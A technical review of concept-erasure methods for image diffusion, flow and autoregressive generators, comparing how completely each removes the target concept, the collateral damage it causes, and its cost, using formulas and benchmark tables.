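*Ablating Concepts*, by Kumari's group, explicitly replaces the target concept with an anchor concept by training the model's prediction for the target to match its prediction for the anchor. In the paper's Grumpy Cat example, the anchor is "cat". If the model predicts 0.4 for "cat" and 0.2 for the empty prompt, the training target for "Grumpy Cat" becomes 0.4, and guidance gives 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 1.7, as if the user had typed "cat". This keeps the numbers in the model's normal range. Some methods use the empty prompt as the anchor, which makes the target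 0.2 and cancels the effect of guidance.

The choice of anchor also affects how much the erasure damages other concepts. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, using 25 object classes in five groups: dogs, vehicles, instruments, buildings and equipment. They erased one concept at a time, generated 500 pictures of every class, and checked how often a classifier included the right class in its top five guesses.

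With the empty prompt as anchor, erasing the English springer, a breed of spaniel, removed it completely but also badly damaged the other dogs. Most of the other groups were unharmed. The exceptions were the bell cote (a small structure that holds church bells) and the oboe, which the original model drew correctly only about 60% of the time. Almost every erasure damaged these two, even the erasure of Taylor Swift. A test for damage should therefore include concepts that the original model drew unreliably, as well as close neighbours of the erased concept. Erasing one concept could also harm another even when erasing the second did not harm the first.

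Bui's group then erased the same concepts with seven different anchors. A synonym did the least damage to other concepts, but the model kept drawing the target. Unrelated anchors did about as much damage as the empty prompt. The best anchor was a close relative that looks different, such as another breed of spaniel for the English springer, or a moving van for a garbage truck. It preserved other concepts better than the broader category did, which contradicts part of Kumari's advice.

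To find such anchors automatically, Bui and colleagues alternate between searching for an anchor a and training the model:

min over weights, max over a: ‖ε_new(c) − ε_old(a)‖² + λ‖ε_new(a) − ε_old(a)‖²

Training lowers both terms. The first makes the new model treat the target c like the anchor, and the second keeps the anchor itself unchanged. The search for an anchor raises both terms. Raising the first rules out synonyms, because their predictions would be nearly the same as the target's. Raising the second picks out concepts that the edit is currently damaging, which are usually close neighbours of the target. The anchor can be a weighted mixture of several concepts. Raising the first term alone would favour the most distant concept available, which the researchers' measurements show is a poor anchor, so the method depends heavily on λ, which balances the two terms.

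Replacing a breed of dog with a closely related concept is harmless, but a concept closely related to a living painter may be another living painter, who would have the same complaint. Developers who let a program choose the anchor should at least exclude any concept they might later have to erase.

### Protecting everything else

Because the same weights produce all of the model's predictions, training on one prompt also changes the predictions for other prompts. The prediction for the empty prompt matters most, because guidance uses it for every picture. In the running example, suppose training moves e0 from 0.2 to 0.25, while the prediction for a harmless prompt stays at 0.5. The guided prediction for that prompt falls from 2.45 to 0.25 + 7.5 × 0.25 = 2.125. This drop is 6.5 times as large as the change in e0.

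Hong and colleagues therefore add a penalty, ‖ε_new(z_t, t, ∅) − ε_old(z_t, t, ∅)‖², where ∅ is the empty prompt. They also train only the difference between the predictions with and without the concept's name. They recommend about 200 updates, a fifth as many as ESD uses, because each further update risks degrading the rest of the model.

Zhao and colleagues tested a similar penalty on seven earlier methods. With Ablating Concepts, recognition of the erased objects fell from 12.4% to 7.2%, and recognition of the other objects rose from 75.7% to 82.9%. With ESD, recognition of the other objects also rose, from 81.4% to 83.8%, but the erasure became less effective, with recognition of the erased objects rising from 9.2% to 15.2%.

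The empty prompt protects the model in general but doesn't protect any particular neighbouring concept. To do that, Mola and colleagues also train on captioned pictures of other concepts, requiring the new model's predictions for them to match the old model's. Their changes sit in a removable LoRA, so they can get the old predictions by switching it off instead of keeping a second copy of the model in memory. Bui's findings suggest choosing mostly concepts closely related to the target for this set, because erasure is unlikely to affect random objects much.

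### Which denoising steps to alter

The early, noisy steps mostly settle a picture's layout, and the later ones its texture. A concept may depend on only some of these steps, so training on all of them could cause needless damage. *SDErasure* (Miao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) selects the steps for each concept. It uses the denoiser as a classifier to find the steps that matter most to the target, then trains the model to match the anchor's predictions at those steps. Further losses protect the early steps and other concepts. The researchers report that FID, a measure of the distance between two collections of pictures, fell from 9.51 to 6.74 (lower is better) while the method still removed the target.

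Different kinds of concepts seem to act at different times. In *Not All Steps Matter*, Bandara, Kumari and Cheung (2026) compared the output of Stable Diffusion's cross-attention layers for pairs of prompts, one with a concept and one without. They tested 12 kinds of unsafe or sensitive content, 12 objects and 12 styles. The effect of content such as nudity or gore faded fastest over the 30 steps, and the effect of styles lasted longest.

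These are averages over broad categories, and single concepts can behave differently. Mola's group changed the prompt partway through generation to find out when a concept becomes fixed in the image. The colour of a green apple was fixed after five steps, and switching the prompt to "red apple" later had no effect. But changing the prompt after half of the steps could still turn a fox into a dog.

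Other methods use the same steps for every concept. *GRACE* (2026) trains on steps 400 to 800 of 1,000, where 1,000 is pure noise, on the grounds that noisier images contain little meaning and cleaner ones leave little room for change. This is simpler, but if Bandara's measurements are right, it skips some steps at which a style is still active.

### Erasing only one component of a concept

*CoreUnlearn* is based on the idea that a prompt for a church contributes many things to a picture, and that removing one of them may be enough. Zhao's group starts with the difference ec − e0, the same quantity that ESD subtracts, and uses a small additional network to split it into four components that sum to it. The components differ in whether they change with the starting noise and whether they change with the text. The researchers assume that the essence of a concept changes with the text but not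 with the noise.

To make the network separate the components this way, they give it the same concept with two different starting noises and swap the parts that should not depend on the noise. If the separation is right, the swap doesn't change the reconstructed output, so the training penalises any change. They do the same with slightly altered text. Then they fine-tune the cross-attention layers to move the essential component away from its old value while holding the other three in place. Fine-tuning stops after 100 updates, or earlier if the essential component has moved by 3% of the size of the whole difference.

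The main test used Stable Diffusion 1.4, the same ten objects as in the ESD experiments, and nine artists' styles. For each erased concept, Zhao's group generated 1,000 pictures of it and 250 of each concept to preserve, then used classifiers to identify the object or style. The group tested nudity erasure on the I2P prompts.

| | Erased objects recognised | Other objects recognised | Erased styles recognised | Other styles recognised | Exposed body parts detected |
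|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90.5% | 90.5% | 98.9% | 98.9% | 815 |
| ESD | 15.2% | 83.8% | 7.0% | 94.3% | 263 |
| Ablating Concepts | 7.2% | 82.9% | 21.6% | 93.3% | 251 |
| CoreUnlearn | 9.4% | 87.8% | 7.9% | 95.6% | 227 |

CoreUnlearn's advantage is that it preserves other objects better, losing fewer than three percentage points on them, while ESD and Ablating Concepts lose about seven. Allowing the essential component to move by 6% instead of 3% cut the detections of body parts to 80 but made other pictures slightly worse. One of the closed-form edits, which compute new weights from a formula without training, had a similar result, with 76 detections.

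Zhao's group trained only the attention layers in every method and used only the empty prompt for protection. This isolates the effect of the training target, but it is unfair to ESD, whose inventors recommend training other layers for nudity and objects. CoreUnlearn's advantage was smaller on Stable Diffusion 2, where it and Ablating Concepts were almost level on objects, with gaps of 73.4 and 73.0 percentage points between recognition of preserved and erased objects. Zhao's group also acknowledges that CoreUnlearn remains vulnerable to adversarial prompts because it changes the model as little as possible.

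### How failure shows

Distorted pictures are the easiest failure to see. Hong and colleagues found that after fine-tuning with ESD and similar methods, pictures for unrelated prompts could become unrecognisable or take on a different layout, even with the same seed. Comparing pictures from before and after fine-tuning, with fixed seeds, will catch these changes. The comparison should also include prompts for the erased concept, because a removal that replaces a church with garbled imagery is of little use to someone who only asked for a village.

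Damage to other concepts is easier to miss, because they need not resemble the target in meaning. In *Beyond Text Prompts*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) erased guns and then asked for cameras. The original model succeeded 92.5% of the time and the ESD model 68.3%. A model trained with an earlier method, which uses pictures of guns as well as the word, succeeded only 39.7% of the time, presumably because it also learned to avoid the shape of a gun or the way people hold one. Erasing the tench, a freshwater fish, with ESD lowered the score for goldfish from 98.2% to 75.9%.

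Synonyms and related wordings can bring an erased concept back. The prompt "A futuristic plasma rifle" produced weapon-like shapes from models trained to erase guns using text alone. A model fine-tuned with ESD on the word "gun" produced a gun in only 2% of cases when tested with ordinary prompts, but two automated searches for adversarial prompts recovered guns from it in 20% and 47% of cases.

Li and colleagues address this by training on many wordings of the concept. A language model writes variants of its name, such as "gothic church" and "ancient stone church" for a church, and each training step uses a random weighted average of their text vectors in ESD's formula. They combine this with features from reference pictures. The first of the two searches produced guns in 2% of cases with the full method, compared with 38% for a version without the variants. However, the rate did not change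 consistently with the number of variants. It was 12% with 20 variants and 22% with 50, so part of the improvement to 2% may be luck.

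## Editing the attention weights directly, for one concept or many

A developer can use a formula to calculate new weights for the cross-attention matrices W_K and W_V, which turn text vectors into keys and values, instead of fine-tuning them in many small steps. This closed-form edit takes seconds and can cover many concepts at once, but the damage to other concepts grows with the number erased.

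### Solving for the new weights

*Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023) introduced the approach for image generators with a method called TIME. It is meant to change what a model assumes when a prompt leaves something open, such as the colour of roses. The developer supplies two prompts, "a pack of roses" and "a pack of blue roses". The text encoder mixes information between words, so the vector for "roses" in the second prompt carries some of the meaning of "blue". TIME changes W_K and W_V so that "roses" in the first prompt produces nearly the same key and value as "roses" in the second.

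Keys and values depend only on the text, so one edit works at every denoising step and for every picture. They are also easy to control because each is a matrix W multiplied by a vector c. Requiring W to turn c into a chosen output gives linear equations in the entries of W. Finding the matrix with the smallest squared error is then a least-squares problem, like fitting a straight line to points, and has an exact solution.

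For each of the two matrices, TIME minimises

Σ ‖Wc_i − W_old c_i*‖² + λ‖W − W_old‖²

Here W_old is the original matrix and W is the new one. c_i is the vector of a word in the first prompt, and c_i* is the vector of the same word in the second. The last term keeps the new matrix close to the old one, and λ sets how strongly. An edit took about 0.4 seconds on a consumer graphics card and changed 2.2% of the denoiser's weights in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

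Orgad's group tested 104 such edits. Turning "a dog" into "a green dog", for example, should also make puppies green but leave cats unchanged. The edited models showed the new attribute in 88% of pictures for the edited prompt and in 69% for related prompts. For neighbouring prompts, which the edit should not have affected, the share of correct pictures fell from 90% to 68%. FID on ordinary captions improved slightly, so it did not reveal this damage. TIME's λ term protects all directions in the space of text vectors equally, so it gives cats no extra protection.

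### Unified Concept Editing

In *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) let the developer list the concepts to protect. Their method, UCE, minimises

Σ_{i in E} ‖Wc_i − v_i*‖² + Σ_{j in P} ‖Wc_j − W_old c_j‖²

E is the set of concepts to erase and P the set to preserve, and c_i and c_j are their text vectors. The desired output v_i* is what the original matrix produces for the anchor concept. The anchor can be "art" for an artist's name or the empty prompt for nudity. Setting the derivative to zero gives

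W = (Σ v_i* c_iᵀ + Σ W_old c_j c_jᵀ)(Σ c_i c_iᵀ + Σ c_j c_jᵀ)⁻¹

where ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, ⁻¹ is the matrix inverse, and the sums again run over E and P. The inverse exists only if the listed vectors together cover all 768 dimensions of the text space. UCE therefore also adds a preservation term for each coordinate direction. If the developer lists no other preserved concepts, UCE is the same as TIME.

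A two-dimensional example, without the extra terms, shows what the formula does. Let the old matrix be the identity, which leaves every vector unchanged. The target is (1, 0), which the edit should send to (0, 0), and the preserved concept is (0.6, 0.8). The first bracket in the solution is then the matrix with rows (0.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), and the second, before inversion, has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Multiplying the first by the inverse of the second gives the new matrix:

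| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| First row | 0 | 0.75 |
| Second row | 0 | 1 |

This matrix sends (1, 0) to (0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) to (0.75 × 0.8, 0.8) = (0.6, 0.8), so it meets both requirements exactly. But it also moves (0, 1), a concept on neither list, to (0.75, 1). Because the target is erased, the first coordinate of the input can't affect the output. The 0.6 in the preserved concept must therefore come from the second coordinate, so the matrix sets the first coordinate of every output to 0.75 times the second coordinate of the input. In a real model, erasing one painter and protecting another could change the images generated for a third.

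UCE nevertheless did well on the ten object classes from the ESD experiments, even with no list of concepts to preserve. On average, a classifier recognised the erased object in 2.6% of pictures, about a fifth of the rate after ESD. It recognised the other nine objects in 79.8% of pictures, so UCE avoided the damage that ESD had caused to them. When UCE erased all ten objects together, the classifier recognised them in 4.0% of pictures.

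### Why damage builds up

Suppose the developer in the example notices the damage to (0, 1) and adds it to the preserved list. No two-by-two matrix can meet all three requirements, so least squares gives a compromise with rows (0.18, 0.24) and (0, 1). This matrix sends the target to (0.18, 0), so some of it survives. The first preserved concept moves to (0.3, 0.8) and the second to (0.24, 1). Every concept on either list adds a requirement, but the matrix stays the same size. A real text vector has 768 dimensions, so the matrix can meet more requirements, but similar concepts tend to have similar vectors, which makes their requirements conflict sooner.

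Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*. With one target, a preserved vector that overlaps with it must move by at least a certain fraction of the distance the target moves. The fraction depends on the overlap, measured in a way that accounts for the whole list. In the example, the target moves by 0.82 and (0.6, 0.8) moves by 0.30, so the fraction is 0.37.

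Gandikota and colleagues tested how many artists UCE can remove. From a list of 1,000, they erased some and preserved the rest:

| Artists erased | FID (lower is better) | Match between picture and prompt (CLIP score) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.49 | 31.32 |
| 100 | 15.09 | 30.08 |
| 500 | 72.40 | 21.06 |
| 1,000 | 85.48 | 16.79 |

General image quality held steady with up to 100 artists erased but had collapsed by 500. However, the preserved list shrank as the erased list grew, so some of the damage may come from preserving fewer artists. Even with ten artists erased, the styles of artists on neither list stayed nearly unchanged only if the preserved list had at least 500 names.

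### One add-on per concept

A model fine-tuned to remove many concepts one after another tends to lose what it learned earlier, while training on all of them together makes them interfere with each other. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) designed *MACE* to avoid both problems by combining closed-form edits with a separate LoRA for each concept.

The first step deals with the words around the target, which carry part of its meaning because the text encoder mixes information between words. When Lu's group replaced the vector for "puppy" with the one for the end of the prompt, the model still drew a puppy. MACE therefore uses least squares to give the surrounding words the keys and values they would have if the target were replaced by a more general word, such as "sky" for "airplane". This step leaves the target word itself unchanged and preserves the outputs for a large set of ordinary captions.

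The second step deals with the target's own name. The model generates eight images of each target, and a segmentation program marks where the target appears. MACE then trains a small LoRA on W_K and W_V to reduce the attention weights between these areas and the target's name. It trains mostly on steps 200 to 400 of 1,000, where the images are fairly clean. In noisier steps, a portrait of Paul Walker could still become one of Paul Wesley, so changing those steps could damage the model's images of every celebrity called Paul.

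Finally, MACE merges the LoRAs into one pair of matrices per layer. It records what each LoRA outputs for its own target and uses least squares to find a single matrix that reproduces all these outputs, with further terms for preserved concepts. The result is still a compromise, but the outputs it is fitted to come from LoRAs that each successfully removed one concept. Averaging the LoRAs would dilute them, since each of 100 equally weighted LoRAs would contribute only 1% of its change.

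### Using directions that preserved concepts leave free

*SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) preserves concepts more strictly. It requires the change to the matrix, ΔW, to satisfy ΔW c_j = 0 for every preserved vector c_j, so the edit can only use directions at right angles to all of them. If (0.6, 0.8) is the only preserved vector in the example, the edit can use the direction (0.8, −0.6), and complete erasure gives the same matrix as UCE. If (0, 1) is also preserved, no direction is left and the matrix cannot be changed. UCE would still erase most of the target, but it would damage both preserved concepts.

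The extra terms that make UCE's inverse exist cause an error on preserved concepts when their vectors overlap with a target. In the original example, giving each coordinate direction a weight of 0.1 moves (0.6, 0.8) to about (0.53, 0.8). But no preserved vector moves if all of them are at right angles to all the targets, so Li's group overstate the problem when they argue that UCE always leaves some error on preserved concepts.

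A long list of preserved concepts leaves few free directions, so SPEED first shortens it. It calculates a trial edit without any protection and keeps only the concepts that this edit would change more than average. It then adds slight variations of these concepts and protects the empty prompt and the marker that starts every prompt. These refinements matter more than the constraint itself. After SPEED erased Van Gogh with the bare constraint, the average FID for four other artists was 50.4, worse than UCE's 44.5. With all the refinements, it was 29.4.

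MACE's main test of scale was the removal of up to 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Li's group repeated it with several methods and used a program that recognises celebrities to check the results. Another 100 celebrities served as the preserved list. Before any edit, the program recognised about 90% of people in both groups. The table shows its results afterwards, with RECE, a variant of UCE designed to resist adversarial prompts, among the methods:

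| | Erased people recognised (10 erased) | Preserved people recognised (10 erased) | Erased people recognised (100 erased) | Preserved people recognised (100 erased) | Time for 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating Concepts | 60.8% | 77.9% | 42.9% | 58.8% | 9,000 s |
| UCE | 0.2% | 71.2% | 0.0% | 20.9% | 2.1 s |
| RECE | 0.3% | 67.4% | 2.4% | 23.7% | 11 s |
| MACE | 1.6% | 87.7% | 4.8% | 80.2% | 1,736 s |
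| SPEED | 1.8% | 89.1% | 5.9% | 85.5% | 5 s |

UCE's perfect score for erasing 100 people is misleading, because its CLIP score for ordinary captions fell from 26.5 to 13.5, meaning the model had largely stopped following prompts. Erasing 100 artists did little harm in UCE's own test, but that test used a preserved list of 900 names. MACE and SPEED both left the model usable after erasing the 100 people, and SPEED preserved slightly more in a fraction of the time. However, preservation was measured on people the edit was set to protect. FID on ordinary captions is a better guide to the effect on everyone else, and it was 45.0 for SPEED, 50.4 for MACE and 185.5 for UCE.

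Erasing specific concepts can also damage general ones. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the model gets worse at drawing a "person" as the number of erased celebrities rises from 10 to 30 and 50. This is plausible, since every celebrity shares features with people in general, and each removal takes away a little of what they share.

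SuPLoRA has a language model group the targets under broader concepts, such as macaws and bald eagles under "bird", and then trains one LoRA for each group. A LoRA adds a term BAx to a layer's output, where the matrix A acts first on the text vector x. SuPLoRA chooses A so that it gives zero for the main directions of the broader concept's text vectors, freezes it, and trains only B. For example, if the broader concept were "person" and its text vector were (0.6, 0.8), A could be the row (0.8, −0.6), because 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. The LoRA would then have no effect on "person", whatever values B took in training.

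This guarantee applies to each LoRA separately. SuPLoRA then merges the LoRAs with a method from MACE, and the merged matrix only approximates their outputs. Tu's group report that SuPLoRA balances erasure and image quality better than earlier methods when erasing a mixture of celebrities, objects and pornographic content.

### Guarantees and their conditions

The method that Zhang and colleagues propose uses two projections. The first chooses the anchor. The developer names several safe concepts, and the method finds the combination of their vectors that is closest to the target. A closer anchor usually requires a smaller change to the weights. The second confines the change to directions that the preserved concepts do not use, as in SPEED. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span these free directions, c is the target and c* the anchor, then

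ΔW = W_old(c* − c)xᵀUᵀ / ‖x‖², with x = Uᵀc

In the original example, U is the single column (0.8, −0.6), x is 0.8, and the formula again gives the matrix with rows (0, 0.75) and (0, 1).

Zhang's group prove that the edited matrix gives exactly the old output for every preserved vector and every combination of preserved vectors. The theorem doesn't cover other concepts, such as (0, 1) in the example. Erasure requires x to be non-zero, so the target must not be a combination of preserved vectors. If the list of preserved vectors is long, the developer can protect only its main directions, which leaves more room for the edit but allows a small, bounded error.

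The guarantee also covers only the listed vectors, and a real prompt produces slightly different ones because the text encoder adds information about each word's position and the words around it. This helps explain why recognition of other objects still fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points in tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, compared with 6.7 for UCE and 19.5 for ESD. Recognition of the erased objects was 0.8%, compared with 7.8% for UCE. However, more than two-thirds of UCE's figure came from golf balls, which UCE had erased almost completely in its own test.

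Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026) use similar geometry during generation in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*. Their method, CARE, leaves the weights alone and edits the value vectors in each cross-attention layer. If a word's value vector v resembles the target's value vector t, CARE subtracts the part of v that points in a direction d:

d = (BᵀB/M + γI)⁻¹ t

The rows of B are the value vectors of M concepts to keep, usually six, and I is the identity matrix. With a very large γ, d points in the same direction as t, as in the earlier method AdaVD. As γ approaches zero, d approaches the part of t that is at right angles to all the kept vectors. In that limit, CARE leaves the kept value vectors and all their combinations unchanged.

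The main tests used γ = 0.2 or 0.5, where this guarantee does not hold. In a smaller test on Bruce Lee, lower values erased almost nothing. His CLIP score was about 30 at γ = 0.05 and 0.10, close to that of the unedited model, but fell to 17 at 0.20. The guarantee is therefore of little practical use here, but the compromise often works well. CARE removed Snoopy slightly more thoroughly than AdaVD did and changed all five other test concepts less. It was less successful at removing Snoopy and Mickey Mouse together. Mickey's CLIP score fell from 26.6 to 22.6, compared with 19.9 for AdaVD.

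The choice of concepts to keep also affects how much of the target survives. With t = (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) as the only kept vector, the exact form of CARE turns the target into (0.36, 0.48), a shorter version of the kept vector. The more similar the kept vector is to the target, the more of the target is left. In the Bruce Lee test, keeping closely related concepts gave the weakest erasure, with a CLIP score of 22.9 instead of 17.2. For fine-tuning, however, the evidence favours protecting concepts closely related to the target.

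Better geometry may not remove this conflict entirely. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) proves a lower limit on the damage that robust erasure does to other concepts, and the limit rises with the overlap between their activations and the target's. This is compatible with exact preservation in a single layer, which guarantees neither the preservation of unlisted concepts nor robust erasure. A developer can estimate the overlap from the original model before erasing anything, to see which targets are likely to cause the most damage.

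### Time, data and undoing an edit

Zhang's group timed several methods on one graphics card. UCE took 7.2 seconds and double projections 7.4 seconds, compared with 11.2 minutes for ESD and 91.4 minutes for the automatic anchor search from Bui's group. CARE needs 1.2 seconds of preparation, but it has to run for every picture.

The closed-form methods UCE, SPEED and double projections need only text, as ESD does, but they depend more than ESD on a good list of concepts to preserve. MACE also needs generated pictures and masks. Most of Ablating Concepts' running time goes to preparing data, which took 9,290 of 10,419 seconds for ten concepts in the comparison that Upman and colleagues cite.

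Closed-form edits are easy to undo. A developer who has saved the original W_K and W_V can put them back and recover the original model exactly. If the original model is public, anyone else can do the same, and a user with the code can skip CARE. Starting from the original weights is also the best way to add a concept later. Recalculating the edit for the complete list of concepts takes only seconds, whereas editing an already edited model would preserve its errors.

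### Changing the text layers only

Editing W_K and W_V changes how the denoiser processes a word, so it works best for concepts that users have to name. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that existing closed-form edits, which are based on a few prompts that name the target, consistently miss paraphrases that suggest it without naming it. These edits are also poorly suited to removing nudity, which often appears without being requested. In one comparison on the I2P prompts, UCE reduced detected nudity by 49%, while ESD-u reduced it by 64%.

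These edits leave the layers that form shapes and textures unchanged, so a model edited to erase "church" can probably still draw one. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) distinguishes between guiding a model away from a concept and destroying its ability to draw it. Editing only W_K and W_V is closer to guiding the model away, and researchers have recovered concepts after such edits.

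## Erasing from flow transformers, autoregressive models and video generators

Most of the methods described so far were built for Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose U-Net predicts noise and receives the prompt through cross-attention. Newer generators differ in one or more of these respects. ESD's training target still works with most of these changes, but closed-form edits often no longer work on a model's inner layers.

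### What changed after the U-Net

Flow models such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 predict a velocity instead of noise. In training, developers mix noise n and a picture d along a straight line, x_t = (1 − t)n + td, and the network learns to predict the velocity from noise to picture, d − n. If a value is 1.0 in the noise and 0.2 in the picture, its velocity is −0.8 at every t. To generate a picture, the program starts from noise and follows the predicted velocities.

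The same velocity also equals (x_t − n)/t, so a velocity prediction is a noise prediction that has been negated, rescaled and shifted by an amount that doesn't depend on the prompt. ESD's formula keeps the same form, with velocities in place of noise predictions.

Guidance may matter more than the switch to velocities. FLUX.1 Schnell, a fast version of FLUX, has a default guidance scale of 1, according to *FlowErase-RL* (2026). In the earlier example, guidance at 7.5 turned ESD's target of −0.1 into −2.05. At a scale of 1, the target stays at −0.1, so guidance does not amplify the removal.

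FLUX is a transformer without separate cross-attention layers. It puts text and image tokens into one sequence, where they all exchange information through joint attention. Closed-form edits work in Stable Diffusion because W_K and W_V receive only text, but the inner layers of FLUX receive text vectors that earlier layers have already mixed with the image. In *GEM*, Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore applied UCE only to the layers through which text enters FLUX. They could not adapt UCE to Stable Diffusion 3, which combines vectors from different text encoders before those layers.

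Joint attention is the obstacle, but some transformers don't use it. The video transformer Wan2.1 still passes the text directly to every layer, and *FADE* (2026) edits the model's key and value matrices with nearly the same formula as UCE.

Suppressing attention to the target's name is still possible in FLUX, but fragile. In *EraseAnything++*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) removed concepts by setting the attention weights for the tokens in their names to zero. A misspelling such as "Nikke" for Nike brought the concept back because it produced different tokens.

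FLUX also uses a different text encoder from Stable Diffusion. It replaces CLIP with T5, a language model trained to represent whole sentences. Fan's group found that the three words with T5 vectors closest to that of "nude" were "lean", "deer" and "girl". Methods that use such distances to find synonyms or neighbouring concepts will therefore pick the wrong ones. T5's output is also about 18 times as large as CLIP's, so automatic searches over text vectors need much more computation. Some newer generators use a full large language model as the encoder, and single-word distances may be just as unreliable there.

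### EraseAnything

*EraseAnything* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presented the first erasure method designed for flow transformers. It trains a LoRA using losses that Fan and colleagues describe in their extension of the method. Two of these losses remove the target: ESD's loss, computed with velocities, and a penalty on attention to the target's tokens. The program shuffles the words of each training prompt so that the model can't simply learn to ignore a position.

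Another loss keeps the velocity predictions for other content unchanged, such as "girl" when the target is "nude". The last one compares attention features. A language model picks three unrelated concepts, and a dictionary tool supplies a synonym such as "naked". Training should move the features of "nude" towards the unrelated concepts and away from the synonym, so that the word loses its visual meaning. (Minimising the formula as printed would do the opposite, so anyone implementing it should check the sign.)

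The extended version adjusts the balance between erasure and preservation during training. It raises the weight on the preservation loss when that loss grows faster than a set tolerance and lowers it otherwise.

Three groups have tested EraseAnything on nudity in FLUX, all with prompts from I2P. The table shows how much each method reduced nudity compared with the original model:

| Test | Model | Measure | ESD | UCE | EraseAnything |
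|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | FLUX.1 dev | Exposed body parts | 48% | 71% | 67% |
| *FlowErase-RL* | FLUX.1 Schnell | Exposed body parts | 30% | not tested | 40% |
| Grebe and colleagues | FLUX.1 dev | Share of pictures with nudity | 13% | 7% | 12% |

Part of the disagreement comes from the measures. A picture that goes from three exposed body parts to one improves the count but still contains nudity. Grebe's group also used only the 931 prompts about nudity, while the other two tests used all 4,703. These differences probably don't explain the gap for UCE. In the test by Fan's group, UCE raised FID from 21.3 to 30.7, whereas Grebe's group found that it changed ordinary pictures less than any other method did. The two groups probably applied it to different layers or at different strengths.

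Grebe and colleagues propose GEM, which moves the model's prediction towards its prediction for a safe prompt and away from its original prediction for the target. GEM lowered the share of I2P pictures with nudity from 20.2% to 6.8%. For simple requests such as a photo of a naked person, 10 of 100 pictures still contained nudity, compared with 73 after UCE and 77 before any edit. However, UCE did best on cartoon characters. It removed Stitch completely and Son Goku in all but one of 100 pictures, and a classifier still recognised three other characters 95% of the time. Editing the layers where text enters seems to be enough when the target has a distinctive name.

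### Erasure as a reward

The methods above specify what the model should predict at each step. *FlowErase-RL* instead gives each finished image a reward and trains the model with GRPO, an algorithm from work on language models. The model generates several images for one prompt, and each image's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes images with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

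For nudity, the reward is

r = neutral − 2 × sensitive + CLIP(picture, safe prompt)

A nudity detector supplies the first two scores. The third measures how well the picture matches a version of the prompt without nudity, which discourages the model from drawing something harmless but irrelevant. If one picture scores 0.9 for neutral and 0.1 for sensitive, another scores the reverse, and both score 0.3 for the match, their rewards are 1.0 and −1.4. In a group of just these two, the advantages are +1 and −1.

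For objects and styles, the erasure reward measures only how well a picture matches a prompt that omits the target. A second reward protects other concepts by measuring how well a picture matches an unrelated prompt and subtracting a penalty for drifting from a reference picture. Each batch uses one of the two rewards. The probability of choosing the preservation reward rises by five percentage points when the running average of the erasure reward reaches 0.7 and drops by five when the average falls below 0.4, so training focuses on erasure until it works and then spends more time on preservation.

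On FLUX.1 Schnell, this reduced total detections of exposed body parts from 602 to 53, but detections of male genitalia rose from 4 to 11. Recognition of erased objects fell to 0.8% of its original level, while recognition of other objects stayed at 98%. With ESD, both figures were about 55%.

The preservation results warrant some caution. The CLIP score on ordinary captions improved from 31.3 to 32.6, but the method trains on CLIP similarity, and some of its preservation prompts come from the same caption collection as the test. Erasing ten objects together worsened FID from 43.6 to 75.1. The method also transfers poorly to the older architecture of Stable Diffusion 1.4, where it removed most nudity but worsened FID from 34.9 to 56.4.

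### Models that draw token by token

An autoregressive generator represents a picture as a sequence of tokens from a fixed visual vocabulary. Like a language model, it predicts each token from the prompt and the tokens before it. ESD can't be applied directly because it compares two predictions for the same noisy picture, and an autoregressive generator doesn't use one. The obvious substitute works poorly. It generates one sequence with the target prompt and another with an empty prompt, then compares their next-token predictions. The two sequences soon show different scenes, so the predictions differ for reasons unrelated to the target. *OBLIVIATE* (Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) found that this method ruined the pictures of a model called Liquid before it removed the Coca-Cola logo.

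Their method, Obliviate, has the frozen original model draw one picture from the target prompt. The model then predicts every token of that picture twice, with the prompt and without it, each time from the same preceding tokens. If zc and z0 are the resulting scores for all tokens in the vocabulary, and η again sets the strength of the removal, the target is

p_target = softmax(z0 − η(zc − z0))

Suppose only two tokens are possible, one for a red logo and one for a plain can. Both score 1 without the prompt, and adding the prompt raises the logo's score to 2. The original model then chooses the logo token 73% of the time. With η = 2, the target scores are −1 for the logo and 1 for the can, which lowers the logo's probability to 12%.

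Obliviate trains on all positions in the sequence at once, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence to match the whole distribution over tokens. Training on a single chosen token at each position erased nudity about as well but raised Liquid's FID to 23.2, compared with 15.4 for the full method. One reason may be that many visual tokens look nearly alike, so training toward only one of them causes needless changes.

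The table shows how often detectors found the target before and after erasure, with FID for the nudity edit:

| | Nudity, risky prompts | Nudity, adversarial prompts (Ring-A-Bell) | Gore | Coca-Cola | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid | 45.8% → 3.7% | 91.6% → 3.2% | 87.7% → 39.1% | 94.6% → 5.2% | 14.2 → 15.4 |
| Emu3-Gen | 45.9% → 5.0% | 82.1% → 11.6% | 86.9% → 56.8% | 98.7% → 4.1% | 12.1 → 15.3 |
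| Janus-Pro | 62.1% → 18.1% | 55.8% → 1.1% | 94.7% → 77.8% | 87.8% → 0.2% | 12.4 → 12.3 |

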